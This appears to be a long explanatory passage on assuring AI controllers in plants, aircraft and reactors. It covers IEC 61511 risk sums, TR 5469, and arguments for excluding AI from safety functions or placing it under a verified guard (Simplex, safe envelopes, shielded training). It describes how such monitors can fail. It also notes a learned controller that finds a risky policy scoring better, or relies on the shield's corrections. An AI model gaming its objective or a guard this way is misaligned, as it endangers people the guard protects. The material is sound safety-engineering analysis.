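This kind of calculation applies only up to one demand a year, the highest rate at which HSE's *Control systems* treats a safety function as low-demand. When demands are more frequent, one is likely to occur before the next test finds a hidden fault, so engineers specify how often the function may fail rather than the probability that it is in a failed state. For the vessel, the limit on dangerous failures is 0.000005 / 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or about 6 in 100 million hours. This is SIL 3 on the standard's separate hourly scale, and it doesn't depend on how often the controller fails.

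Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent. Suppose the original controller and the shutdown system shared a pressure sensor whose faults caused one in ten control failures. Then, 0.01 times a year, a sensor fault would cause a control failure and also disable the shutdown function. Only the relief valve would remain, giving 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year, or 20 times the tolerated rate. A learned controller could also make the valve's assumed failure probability too low. If designers sized the valve for one inlet stuck open, and the new controller can open three at once, the valve might be too small even when it works.

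### What a plant may claim for its controller

The starting figure of 0.1 control failures a year comes from a limit in IEC 61511. When an ordinary control system is the source of a hazard, a company may not assume that it has a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is 0.088 failures a year, which most companies round to 0.1.

Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to the US process safety committee since 1994, thinks this is probably the most disputed clause in the standard. He agrees with its critics that the figure is pessimistic, since it implies that a very small plant with 100 control loops would have ten failures a year. But he defends the limit because anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller, and should do the work that SIL 1 requires. He adds that in many plants, people can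 change the settings of an ordinary control system without a formal review, so human error causes failures that hardware statistics don't include.

The second reason applies even more strongly to a learned controller, since retraining can change its behaviour in every situation at once.

The limit caps the credit a controller can get, but a controller doesn't automatically qualify for 0.1 a year. Companies use 0.1 as a generic figure for all their control loops, and Marszal says statistics on hardware failures show that it is usually cautious. Nobody has comparable statistics for learned controllers. Under the statistical rule that Tan cites, supporting a rate below 0.1 a year at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 years of operation without a dangerous failure. ENEOS's controller had run for about four years by 2026. Even if it had no dangerous failures, those four years would support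 only a rate below 0.75 a year, which would also require SIL 3 on the gas vessel.

A company that installs a new learned controller should therefore probably start by assuming a failure rate closer to one a year than to 0.1 a year. It might justify a lower rate by putting fixed limits on the controller's outputs, like those at ENEOS, because an engineer can check the limits without understanding the model.

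IEC 61511 also limits how much protection a plant can credit to an ordinary control system. In a Kenexis episode recorded in January 2025, Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, in which burning gas heats liquid inside tubes. If the liquid stops flowing, the tubes can overheat and burst. Many operators program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow drops, so they can avoid putting it out and going through a long restart. They may count this as a protection layer, but it can reduce the calculated risk by at most a factor of 10.

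Even this credit is doubtful if the control system caused the problem. If a failed sensor led the controller to stop the flow, the controller can't use that sensor to detect that the flow has stopped. So the company with the AI controller on its gas vessel could not safely get its extra one-in-ten layer by adding a few lines to the program that contains the AI.

### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

IEC 61511 gives engineers a way to account for a bad controller, but no method for assessing a learned component. In January 2024, the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report on the subject, TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. (IEC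 61508 advises against AI at its higher levels.)

The report covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in control of equipment that non-AI safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It then offers an example of a finer classification, with letters for how close the AI is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to close the shutdown valve |
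| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A diagnostic program that looks for failing sensors |
| B1, B2 | A development tool only, for functions that can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automatic decisions | A program that helps engineers write the shutdown logic |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the shutdown function has to act |
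| D | Outside the safety function and isolated so that it has no effect on it | A program in a separate "sandbox" |

A second scale grades the technology by how far engineers can develop and review it under existing standards. In Class I, those standards are sufficient. In Class II, they leave gaps, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill them. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. A single component can contain parts from several classes. For example, the ordinary C++ code that does a neural network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

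The two scales together determine what a developer has to do. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A to C. According to the report, no adequate methods are known for Class III technology at those levels. Level D is the only level where existing methods suffice for every class, and the only one where the AI may continue to learn in service.

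The AI controller on the gas vessel fits the report's example of level C, an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand on a safety system, because it raised that demand from 0.1 to 1 a year. It fits even though a separate system protects against its mistakes, which might suggest level D. If the controller's network is Class III, the report contains no method for it, whereas under IEC 61511 the engineers would put the higher demand rate into their calculation.

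The older approach seems more useful here, as long as someone can defend a figure for the controller's failure rate. If nobody can, the engineers could assume that the controller constantly causes trouble and design the shutdown function to the hourly limit, which doesn't depend on that rate. Sufficient isolation would then bring the controller close to level D, though the plant would be intolerable to run if the controller really did cause trouble constantly.

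Myklebust and his co-authors expect companies to put AI inside safety instrumented functions only "in rare cases". They see more use for it in time-consuming work around those functions, such as checking a new hazard analysis against old ones or classifying failure reports. A company that did put AI inside a function would also have to prepare data, train the model and watch for changes in its inputs, and existing functional safety standards don't cover these steps.

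ISO and the IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements as well as descriptions. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to DIN's German project page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, engineers are to use Part 1 with the existing functional safety standards, so IEC 61511 would continue to apply. The committee ballot on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, but a committee draft still needs further approval before publication. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to require technical specifications like this one in practice, although these rank below full international standards.

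### Why an aircraft cannot copy the plant

The shutdown function on the gas vessel can be simple because the vessel has a safe state that is easy to reach. Closing the valve stops more gas from coming in. An aircraft in flight has no such state, since something has to keep flying it until it lands. A backup for its flight controls has to be able to fly the aircraft, which makes it far more complicated than the vessel's 14 bar rule.

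This difference may help explain why the two industries treat separation differently. A process plant with a separate shutdown system can use a controller that has no safety integrity level, whereas EASA does not accept the surrounding system as a reason to lower a learned component's assurance level.

Shutting down part of a plant can create new hazards or disrupt production. IEC 61511 requires designers to look for safe states that become dangerous in combination, for example when several units release gas to the same flare at once. Shutting down a fired heater can spoil the product or force the operator to restart a whole distillation column, so some companies delay the shutdown to give the control system time to correct the problem. A power grid is in some ways closer to an aircraft. Disconnecting a power station may protect its equipment, but if enough stations disconnect, they cause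 a blackout, which is one of the harms the grid's operators are trying to prevent.

Plants also differ from aircraft in who sets the target and how often someone has to do the assessment. CDOIF's *PSLG Other Products in Scope* reports that after Buncefield, operators of British fuel sites did detailed calculations for the overfilling of petrol tanks. Some countries set numerical limits on the risk to people outside the plant, but Marszal notes that the United States leaves the judgement to the companies. If the owner of the gas vessel tolerated 0.00005 bursts a year instead of 0.000005, the same AI controller would need only a SIL 2 shutdown function. An aircraft manufacturer can't relax its target in this way because the regulator sets it.

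The protection a learned controller needs therefore depends on each site's relief valves, testing schedule and tolerated risk, none of which the developer controls.

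## The case for keeping AI out of safety functions

The gas vessel could have an AI controller because a separate shutdown function, with no AI in it, would close the valve at 14 bar. Some engineers and regulators would make that arrangement a general rule. Under that rule, a learned component could adjust the inlet valve, forecast demand or recommend a repair, but it could not perform or approve a safety function. It also could not let technicians switch off the shutdown function for maintenance, because that leaves the vessel as exposed as if the function had failed.

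### Why a learned shutdown function could be worse

Suppose a supplier offers to replace the 14-bar rule with a neural network that reads pressure, temperature and flow, and closes the valve when it predicts a burst. On past data, the network acts sooner than the rule and causes fewer unnecessary shutdowns.

The objection is that more frequent tests catch a stuck valve sooner but may never reveal a gap in the network's training. If the training data included no restart with very cold gas, the network may not react to one. The annual test won't reveal this unless technicians happen to simulate a cold restart, and repeating the same test ten times a year wouldn't help.

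Ordinary software can contain design mistakes too, but the 14-bar rule has only one condition, which an engineer can check completely. Nobody can list all the conditions under which the network would act, so engineers have to guess which ones to test. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults.

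Every copy of the network also has the same gap. If 200 plants buy it, their valves will stick on different days, but all 200 networks will miss a cold restart. A second copy on the same vessel would miss it too. The supplier could train a second network with a different design, much as software engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program. The overview of techniques in IEC 61508, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), cautions that separate versions do not prevent errors in interpreting the specification. For a learned component, the training data serve as much of the specification, so two networks trained on the same plant records can share a gap.

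Even a small overlap in the two networks' failures matters. If each network misses 1 demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same demand 1 time in 1,000,000. If a tenth of each network's misses come from a shared gap, both miss at least 1 demand in 10,000, which is at least 100 times as many.

The 14-bar rule is inexpensive to implement and already works. The company can still use the network in the controller, where its early predictions would allow the inflow to be reduced long before the pressure reached 14 bar. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest where a simple measurement, such as pressure, level, temperature or speed, can detect the hazard in time.

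### What IEC 61508 advises against

Some engineers read an entry in IEC 61508 as a rule against using AI in safety functions. The standard's software part has a table that rates design techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). A draft of that part (IEC, 1997) makes no recommendation for or against "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" at SIL 1, and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Analog Devices reports the same ratings from the 2010 edition. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended, but they have to give their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

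The entry is also narrower than it sounds, because it describes an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, and not a network trained on data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text, which reproduces the 2000 edition, describes AI that helps to forecast and correct faults and to support maintenance or supervision. It assumes that the AI's rules could come directly from the specification and that engineers could check them against it. Its two references date from 1986 and 1989.

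The post from Analog Devices nevertheless applies the entry to AI in general, including deep learning. That goes beyond the text, but it is a reasonable inference. If the committee advised against AI whose rules engineers could check, it would probably also have advised against a network that has no written rules. Even read this broadly, though, the entry does not advise against AI at SIL 1.

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, lists AI and machine learning in its table of architecture techniques, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, which describes a planned amendment. The table makes no recommendation for or against them at the lowest grade. The working group wants to clarify that the table mainly covers safety-related functions, and to add examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. This would bring the standard closer to the division between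 protection and other work that supporters of exclusion want.

### The guidance for operational technology

The guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025 has four principles. Operators should understand AI and its risks, decide whether they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

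The agencies' clearest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also note that developers usually build some randomness into the models, so the same input can produce different answers. This makes them unsuitable for a shutdown function, which must close the valve at 14 bar every time.

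The agencies are less definite about other learned components. They caution that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, but they don't rule out the small predictive models in their table that help maintain a safe state. Their guidance is voluntary, and it comes close to banning language models, but not all machine learning, from safety functions.

Much of the practical advice would suit a plant that wanted to keep AI out of its safety functions. Operators should first consider whether an established technology meets the need, limit AI's active control unless a person is involved, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They should also prefer sending data out of the control network to the AI over giving the AI lasting access to the network. An advisory tool connected this way could recommend closing a valve but would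 have no connection through which to close it.

### What nuclear regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have mostly extended their existing rules to AI. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) sets out the shared position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, including Britain, Canada and China. It mainly covers software in the reactor systems most important to safety, and the members state that its requirements "remain applicable" to AI, including machine learning.

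The task force wants evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff, and says an assessor cannot rely only on verifying and testing the finished code. But test results are a large part of the evidence a developer can offer for a neural network. A strict regulator could therefore use these rules, which were written for ordinary software, to reject a shutdown system based on a neural network. The task force does not draw that conclusion itself.

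The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attends the task force's meetings but does not endorse the document for its own regulatory use. It wrote a paper on AI with its Canadian and British counterparts, but the three regulators state that they are setting neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the paper discusses managing AI based on the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the system has. This graded approach is like aviation's and doesn't exclude AI from any particular function.

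In October 2024, the NRC completed a review of whether its rules could deal with AI. In slides on the results, the NRC lists eight areas with possible gaps, including rules that assume a person will take an action and rules for software in critical applications. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the reviewers found the guides on safety-related software adequate for AI but thought extra guidance might be needed. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, said at an event that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC then held a public workshop in September 2025.

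The NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. It says the new term refers to the same technologies.

International work on AI has moved closer to safety functions. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts from across the nuclear field worked through a case of AI monitoring a nuclear plant in real time. Such a system might only give advice at first, but it would monitor the same plant as the protection system.

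### Language models in nuclear licensing

Before a company can run a reactor, it has to explain to a regulator why the plant is safe. Several organisations now want language models to help write these explanations. Microsoft presented a licensing tool to the NRC in September 2024, and the Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2025 that it would use Microsoft's AI to speed up licensing. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships, expects AI trained on past applications to help engineers draft new ones faster.

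Guerra and Khlaaf object to this in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that licensing is meant to make people reason about the plant's safety, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. A language model that produces the document faster doesn't do this reasoning for them. They add that even a tiny mistake in licensing can have cascading consequences.

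Suppose an application for the gas vessel has to explain why its relief valve is large enough. An engineer writing the explanation must work out how many inlets could stick open at once. A language model might instead reuse a paragraph from an older application in which only one inlet could stick open. A reviewer could easily miss the error, because the paragraph would be fluent and familiar, and was correct in the older application.

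Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about security, because commercial language models and the suppliers they depend on have known weaknesses. Giving the models sensitive nuclear data could help states or groups that lack the knowledge to build nuclear weapons. Guerra and Khlaaf consider the promised savings unsubstantiated and conclude that using language models in nuclear infrastructure would probably increase the public's risk of radiation exposure.

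The argument about reasoning is persuasive when a model writes the safety explanation. It is weaker when the model does clerical work, such as finding two chapters that give different sizes for the same valve, because engineers still have to decide which size is right. The concern about sensitive data applies to both uses.

The NRC is adopting generative AI too. In a presentation on its plans, it lists uses that include reviewing licence renewals and applications to run reactors at higher power. It does not suggest there that a model would make the final decision. But if a model helped draft an application and a similar model helped review it, both might miss the same error. This would be a common-cause failure in the approval process, and supporters of exclusion want AI kept out of that process as well.

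### Hazards that only learned perception can detect

Some hazards can't be detected with a single measurement such as pressure. A driverless train has to detect a person on the track, and no single reading from a simple sensor can distinguish a person from a plastic bag. A camera with a neural network might be able to. If the rule forbids the network, the train may have no automatic protection against that hazard.

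Supporters of exclusion can answer that designers should try to remove the hazard first. Many driverless metros do this with fences and platform doors, so the train rarely has to detect people on the track. Where this isn't possible, the neural network could be allowed to trigger the safe action but not to prevent or delay it. Engineers would give it no credit in the risk calculation, so the plant or railway would have to be safe enough without it.

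This compromise can be expensive. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often the real event occurs. Suppose a camera checks a chemical plant for gas leaks once a minute, wrongly reports a leak in 1 of every 100,000 checks, and can shut the plant down. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the camera would cause about five false shutdowns a year. If a real leak occurs once in ten years, the plant would have about 53 false shutdowns for every real leak, and its managers would soon want to disconnect the camera.

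The compromise also requires a safe state that is easy to reach, which an aircraft in flight doesn't have. Supporters of exclusion would have to keep a pilot responsible for looking out and accept pilots' mistakes.

### The safety gains a ban would forgo

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators see safety benefits in AI. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports that they expect it to analyse large volumes of data and do work in hazardous areas that would otherwise put people at risk. According to the American Public Power Association, they also think AI could help achieve results that are hard to get by other means.

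Most of these benefits are still available if AI is kept out of safety functions. A robot can inspect a radioactive room, and a model can search maintenance records for early signs of wear, without performing a safety function. The regulators also count the ability to retrain AI as new information arrives as an advantage. In a safety function this would be a drawback, because every retraining would put the earlier verification in doubt.

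Keeping AI out of a safety function is harder to defend when people currently perform that function badly. Suppose operators fail to respond to an alarm 1 time in 10, and a network would fail 1 time in 100. Over 100 alarms, keeping the network out would lead to nine more failures on average. It is also practical to test the network's reliability, because by the figures in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence.

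Supporters of exclusion have two answers. First, the same text requires the runs to match the demands the system will face in use. If the alarm sounds once in ten years, nearly all 300 runs would have to be simulations, and the engineers who design them might leave out the same cold restart that was missing from the training data. Second, a simple automatic trip might be able to replace the operator, in which case the network should be compared with the trip rather than with the operator. But if no simple trip would work and the simulations are realistic, the case for keeping the operator is weak.

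### When advice becomes a decision

The rule lets AI advise because a person makes the decision. This assumes that the person would notice bad advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a similar assumption. Students in a simulated flying task had to watch gauges and respond when one showed a problem. Some had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended what to do. The researchers had told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

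When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the same problems. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, the students followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

The participants were students in a simulation, and trained operators protecting a real plant might be more careful. The aid was also an ordinary program, not a learned one. But a good learned adviser, like the aid, would be right often enough for people to stop checking it.

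The effect could be large in a plant that relies on its operators. Suppose an advisory tool misses 1 hazard in 100. If the operator overlooks 3 per cent of the hazards that the tool misses, both fail in

0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003,

or 3 hazards in 10,000. If the operator has come to depend on the tool and overlooks 41 per cent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.41 = 0.0041, or 41 in 10,000. The tool has no authority over anything, yet it has made the operator a much weaker protection against its own mistakes.

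CISA and its partners warn of the same problem, and add that operators who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they see and hear themselves. According to NucNet, the three nuclear regulators write of finding "the right balance of trust" between people and AI, but such a balance is difficult to specify or verify.

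Supporters of exclusion can respond by tightening their rule so that AI may advise only if the system would stay safe even when a person followed all its bad advice and missed every hazard it missed. On the gas vessel, an operator who trusts the AI completely still cannot stop the shutdown function from closing the valve at 14 bar, so the advice is acceptable. The Californian outage-checking agents are a less clear case. If reviewers came to accept every request the agents passed, the agents would in effect be approving which lines could be out of service. Whether the rule allowed this would depend on what else would catch a dangerous combination of outages.

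## The case for AI acting under a verified guard

Supporters of exclusion can accept AI advice if the plant would stay safe even when operators followed all of it. Supporters of guards apply the same test to AI that operates the equipment itself. They would let a learned controller issue any command as long as a simpler, verified component can always overrule it. Engineers then have to verify that component, but they don't have to show that the AI is safe.

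The two positions agree about the gas vessel, where the shutdown function contains no AI, but disagree about systems that cannot simply stop. Keeping an aircraft in the air is a safety function, so a strict rule excluding AI from safety functions would keep learned components out of flight controls. Under the guard position, a learned component could fly the aircraft as long as a verified autopilot could take over in time.

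The best-known version of the idea is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar reasoning to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Their "dependability perspective" is to rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers understand thoroughly. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they say that the alternative, making the AI itself trustworthy, is intrinsically difficult and typically provides little credible assurance. The case for a guard doesn't need a claim this strong, since a guard would still be useful around an AI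 that was usually trustworthy.

### How a guard overrules a controller

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct.

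A physical controller is harder to check, because there may be no correct answer to compare its command with. No quick test can show whether 0.08 cubic metres a second is the best inflow for a tank. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might lead to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, and to carry out every other command, even a poor one.

On a solvent tank, a Simplex system might repeat these steps every second:

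1. The untrusted controller, in this case the AI, reads the sensors and commands an inflow.
2. The monitor calculates how high the solvent could get before the fallback controller could stop it.
3. The switching rule compares that height with the limit. If the solvent would stay below the limit, the command goes to the valve. Otherwise, the monitor disconnects the AI.
4. The fallback controller closes the inlet valve.
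5. The return rule reconnects the AI once the level has fallen far enough.

If the monitor disconnected the AI at 9.4 metres and reconnected it at 9.39, the AI could reopen the valve almost at once, and the two controllers would keep alternating. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that such alternation can make a system unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the return point well away from the switching point, for example at 8.5 metres.

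Unlike a plant's shutdown function, a guard can return control to the AI without a manual reset, so it doesn't have to stop production every time it intervenes. But this could also hide a decline in the AI's performance, so engineers should record each intervention and look for the cause.

The fallback controller can do more than close a valve. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

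Sha also describes a flight guidance program that steers an autopilot certified to level A, although engineers could certify the program itself only to level C because it was so complex. So aviation already lets a less rigorously developed component command a more rigorously developed one when both are ordinary software. Supporters of guards would extend this practice to learned components. EASA has so far declined to lower a learned component's assurance level on such grounds.

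Sha's Simplex approach requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the guard, that the guard always runs on time, and that its simple controller works despite the faults they have planned for. None of these properties depends on what an AI has learned, so the tank's owner could retrain the AI every week and keep the same guard. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count this independence as a major advantage because the safety verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after every change.

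Nesti and colleagues built a system of this kind around neural networks. They divided a single chip into two isolated parts, with the network in one and the sensors, monitor and safe controller in the other. The response time of neural-network software can vary widely, so their design can also switch to the safe controller when a command arrives late. They tested it on a pendulum that has to stay upright and on a small wheeled rover, and report that the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the network.

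Running the AI and its guard on one chip saves weight and power, which matters on a drone, but a chip failure could disable both. A chemical plant has room for a second computer, so it has little reason to accept the risk of such a common-cause failure.

### The safe envelope

A monitor that intervenes only after the system breaks its specification is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still meets the requirement not to hit the wall, but no brakes could prevent the crash.

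The safe envelope is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. For the car, it contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop. The envelope depends on the fallback as well as the hazard, so better brakes would make it larger.

Suppose a solvent tank overflows at 10 metres and its level can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute. The guard takes 2.5 minutes to detect a problem and close the valve, and its sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres. The solvent could rise by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 metres before the valve closes, so the guard must act when its sensor shows

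10 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 9.4 metres.

The guard has to assume the fastest possible rise even when the level is barely moving, because the AI could open the valve fully a second later.

If the engineers can only show that the rise will stay below 0.4 metres a minute, the solvent could rise by a full metre in 2.5 minutes. The guard must then act at

10 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 8.9 metres.

The AI loses the use of another half metre of tank, even if the solvent never rises that fast. Better knowledge of the plant therefore lets the guard give the AI more freedom, but if the bound is too optimistic, the guard acts too late.

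Many systems have no formula as simple as this. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a guard can instead use a prepared manoeuvre, such as braking hard. The guard repeatedly calculates what would happen if the manoeuvre began now, and starts it before it is too late for the manoeuvre to work. They note that computers have only recently become fast enough to do this for complicated systems.

Engineers can also calculate the envelope in advance. For simple systems, Nesti and colleagues recommend established mathematical methods, because the region they calculate always lies inside the true envelope. For complicated systems, some researchers train a neural network to estimate the envelope. Nesti and colleagues advise certifying that network before using it in a monitor, but the guard was supposed to avoid the need to certify a neural network.

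### Slowing down near the edge

The 9.4-metre rule leaves the AI free until the last moment and then removes all its control. A guard can be gentler if it limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the envelope. Engineers can do this with a barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. For the tank, the simplest choice is the remaining gap:

h = 9.4 − measured level.

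The barrier-function condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the gap changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The minus sign allows the gap to shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. If α is 0.1 per minute, the level may rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining gap:

| Measured level | Remaining gap | Fastest permitted rise |
|---|---|---|
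| 7.4 m | 2.0 m | 0.20 m a minute |
| 8.4 m | 1.0 m | 0.10 m a minute |
| 9.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.02 m a minute |
| 9.4 m | 0 m | None |

Below 7.4 metres, the guard never interferes, because even the fastest possible rise, 0.2 metres a minute, is within its limit. At 8.4 metres, if the AI commands an inflow that would raise the level by 0.15 metres a minute, the guard cuts the rate to 0.10 and leaves the AI connected. Hobbs and colleagues describe this kind of guard as a filter that keeps the final command as close as possible to the original while enforcing safety. At the permitted rates, the solvent would take at least 23 minutes to rise from 8.4 to 9.3 metres, compared with 4.5 minutes at full speed, and it would never quite reach 9.4.

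The condition is useful only if there is always an available command that satisfies it. For the tank, that command is closing the valve. For the car, a barrier function based only on distance would fail because brakes cannot instantly stop a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, so engineers would have to include speed as well.

The calculation also assumes that the valve responds promptly. Since a real valve might not, the plant should keep the 9.4-metre cut-off as a backup and start the gentler limit a little lower. Nuclear plants use a similar sequence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a plant with a control system for normal running, a limitation system that can intervene before a shutdown is needed, and a separate shutdown system.

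### Training behind a shield

A program that learned by reinforcement on a real tank would sometimes make the tank overflow. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two common ways to make such training safer. Designers can change what the program is trained to maximise, or they can put a guard, which researchers call a shield, around it during training.

Penalising overflows changes the objective, but a risky controller can still score better than a safe one, as it did on the first solvent tank. A shield would stop the program from trying the overflow. When the program commanded full inflow near 9.4 metres, the shield would substitute a safe command, and the program would learn from the resulting cost and level. If the shield's assumptions hold, the tank cannot overflow, however many trials the program runs. Nesti and colleagues list being able to train a network on the physical equipment, instead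 of only in a simulator, among the benefits of their design.

Shielded training can still produce a bad controller. If running close to the limit saves money and the shield always corrects the inflow in time, the program may learn to command too much inflow and rely on the correction. Removing the shield after training would then be dangerous. Designers can discourage this reliance by applying a small penalty for every correction. Hobbs and colleagues say engineers should have some confidence in the main controller even with a permanent guard, because the guard is no substitute for it.

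### The F-16's automatic ground-collision system

The US Air Force already has a guard that can take control from a pilot. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System entered service on F-16 fighters in the autumn of 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016.

The student lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, flying nearby, called three times on the radio for the student to recover. The system then detected an imminent collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of the dive, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds.

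The pilot stayed in command through most of the dive because the guard acts only when a collision is close. Waiting this long is important for a fighter, whose pilots sometimes dive or fly low on purpose. If the guard intervened every time the aircraft pointed at the ground, it would disrupt ordinary flying and pilots would want to turn it off. Waiting also gives a conscious pilot time to recover without help.

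The incident shows that a guard can save an aircraft and its pilot in real service. But a single rescue is weak evidence of how often the system fails to act or acts when it shouldn't. The evidence is also limited because the primary controller was a person, although the same recovery would have worked if an AI had flown the dive.

The system also avoids part of the problem that an aircraft in flight has no easy safe state. It only has to pull up, which gives an unconscious pilot time to wake. If an AI pilot failed permanently, the fallback would have to keep flying and eventually land, so the program to verify would be much larger.

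### Where guards work and where they struggle

A guard needs reliable measurements, a safe state it can reach, and a hazard that engineers can specify precisely. The tank meets all three requirements because a simple sensor measures the level, closing the valve stops the rise, and the specification is a single number. If the downstream plant lowered the level by 0.1 metres a minute, a tank cut off at 9.4 metres would still supply it for 94 minutes while engineers looked for the fault.

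A nuclear reactor is far more complicated than a tank, but its guard can also be fairly simple. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity can show whether the core is in a safe region. The guard doesn't need a detailed model of the reactor. They recommend guards for tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it, as in Sha's sorting example.

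Driving is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a self-driving car with an aircraft that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. The aircraft's guard needs only its position and motion, which ordinary instruments can measure. The car's guard has to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is difficult without AI. They call the aircraft "assuredly" guarded and the car "unassuredly" guarded.

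One answer is to give the guard a different perception system from the car's main one. If the main system uses cameras, the guard might use laser distance measurements and brake for any large object ahead. This would probably catch many of the main system's mistakes. But the two systems may fail in some of the same situations, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that with diverse systems in general, it is very difficult to calculate how much safety the second one adds.

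Even a guard with perfect perception would have to allow for what people might do next. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 21 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. A pedestrian at the kerb could step out when the car is much closer than that. If the guard had to be able to stop for someone two metres ahead, the car could go no faster than about 10 kilometres an hour along a busy pavement, whereas assuming the worst case for the tank meant giving up only 0.6 metres of height. Engineers designing for the road therefore have to assume that most pedestrians will behave sensibly, and they can't verify that assumption as they can verify the capacity of a pump.

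Guards can still prevent some road accidents. For their rover, Nesti and colleagues used an envelope based on limits such as speed and distance from nearby obstacles, because equations are difficult to write for every dangerous situation. Such a guard might stop a delivery robot from hitting a wall, but it would not predict whether a child beside the pavement was about to run after a ball.

### Language-model agents on a power grid

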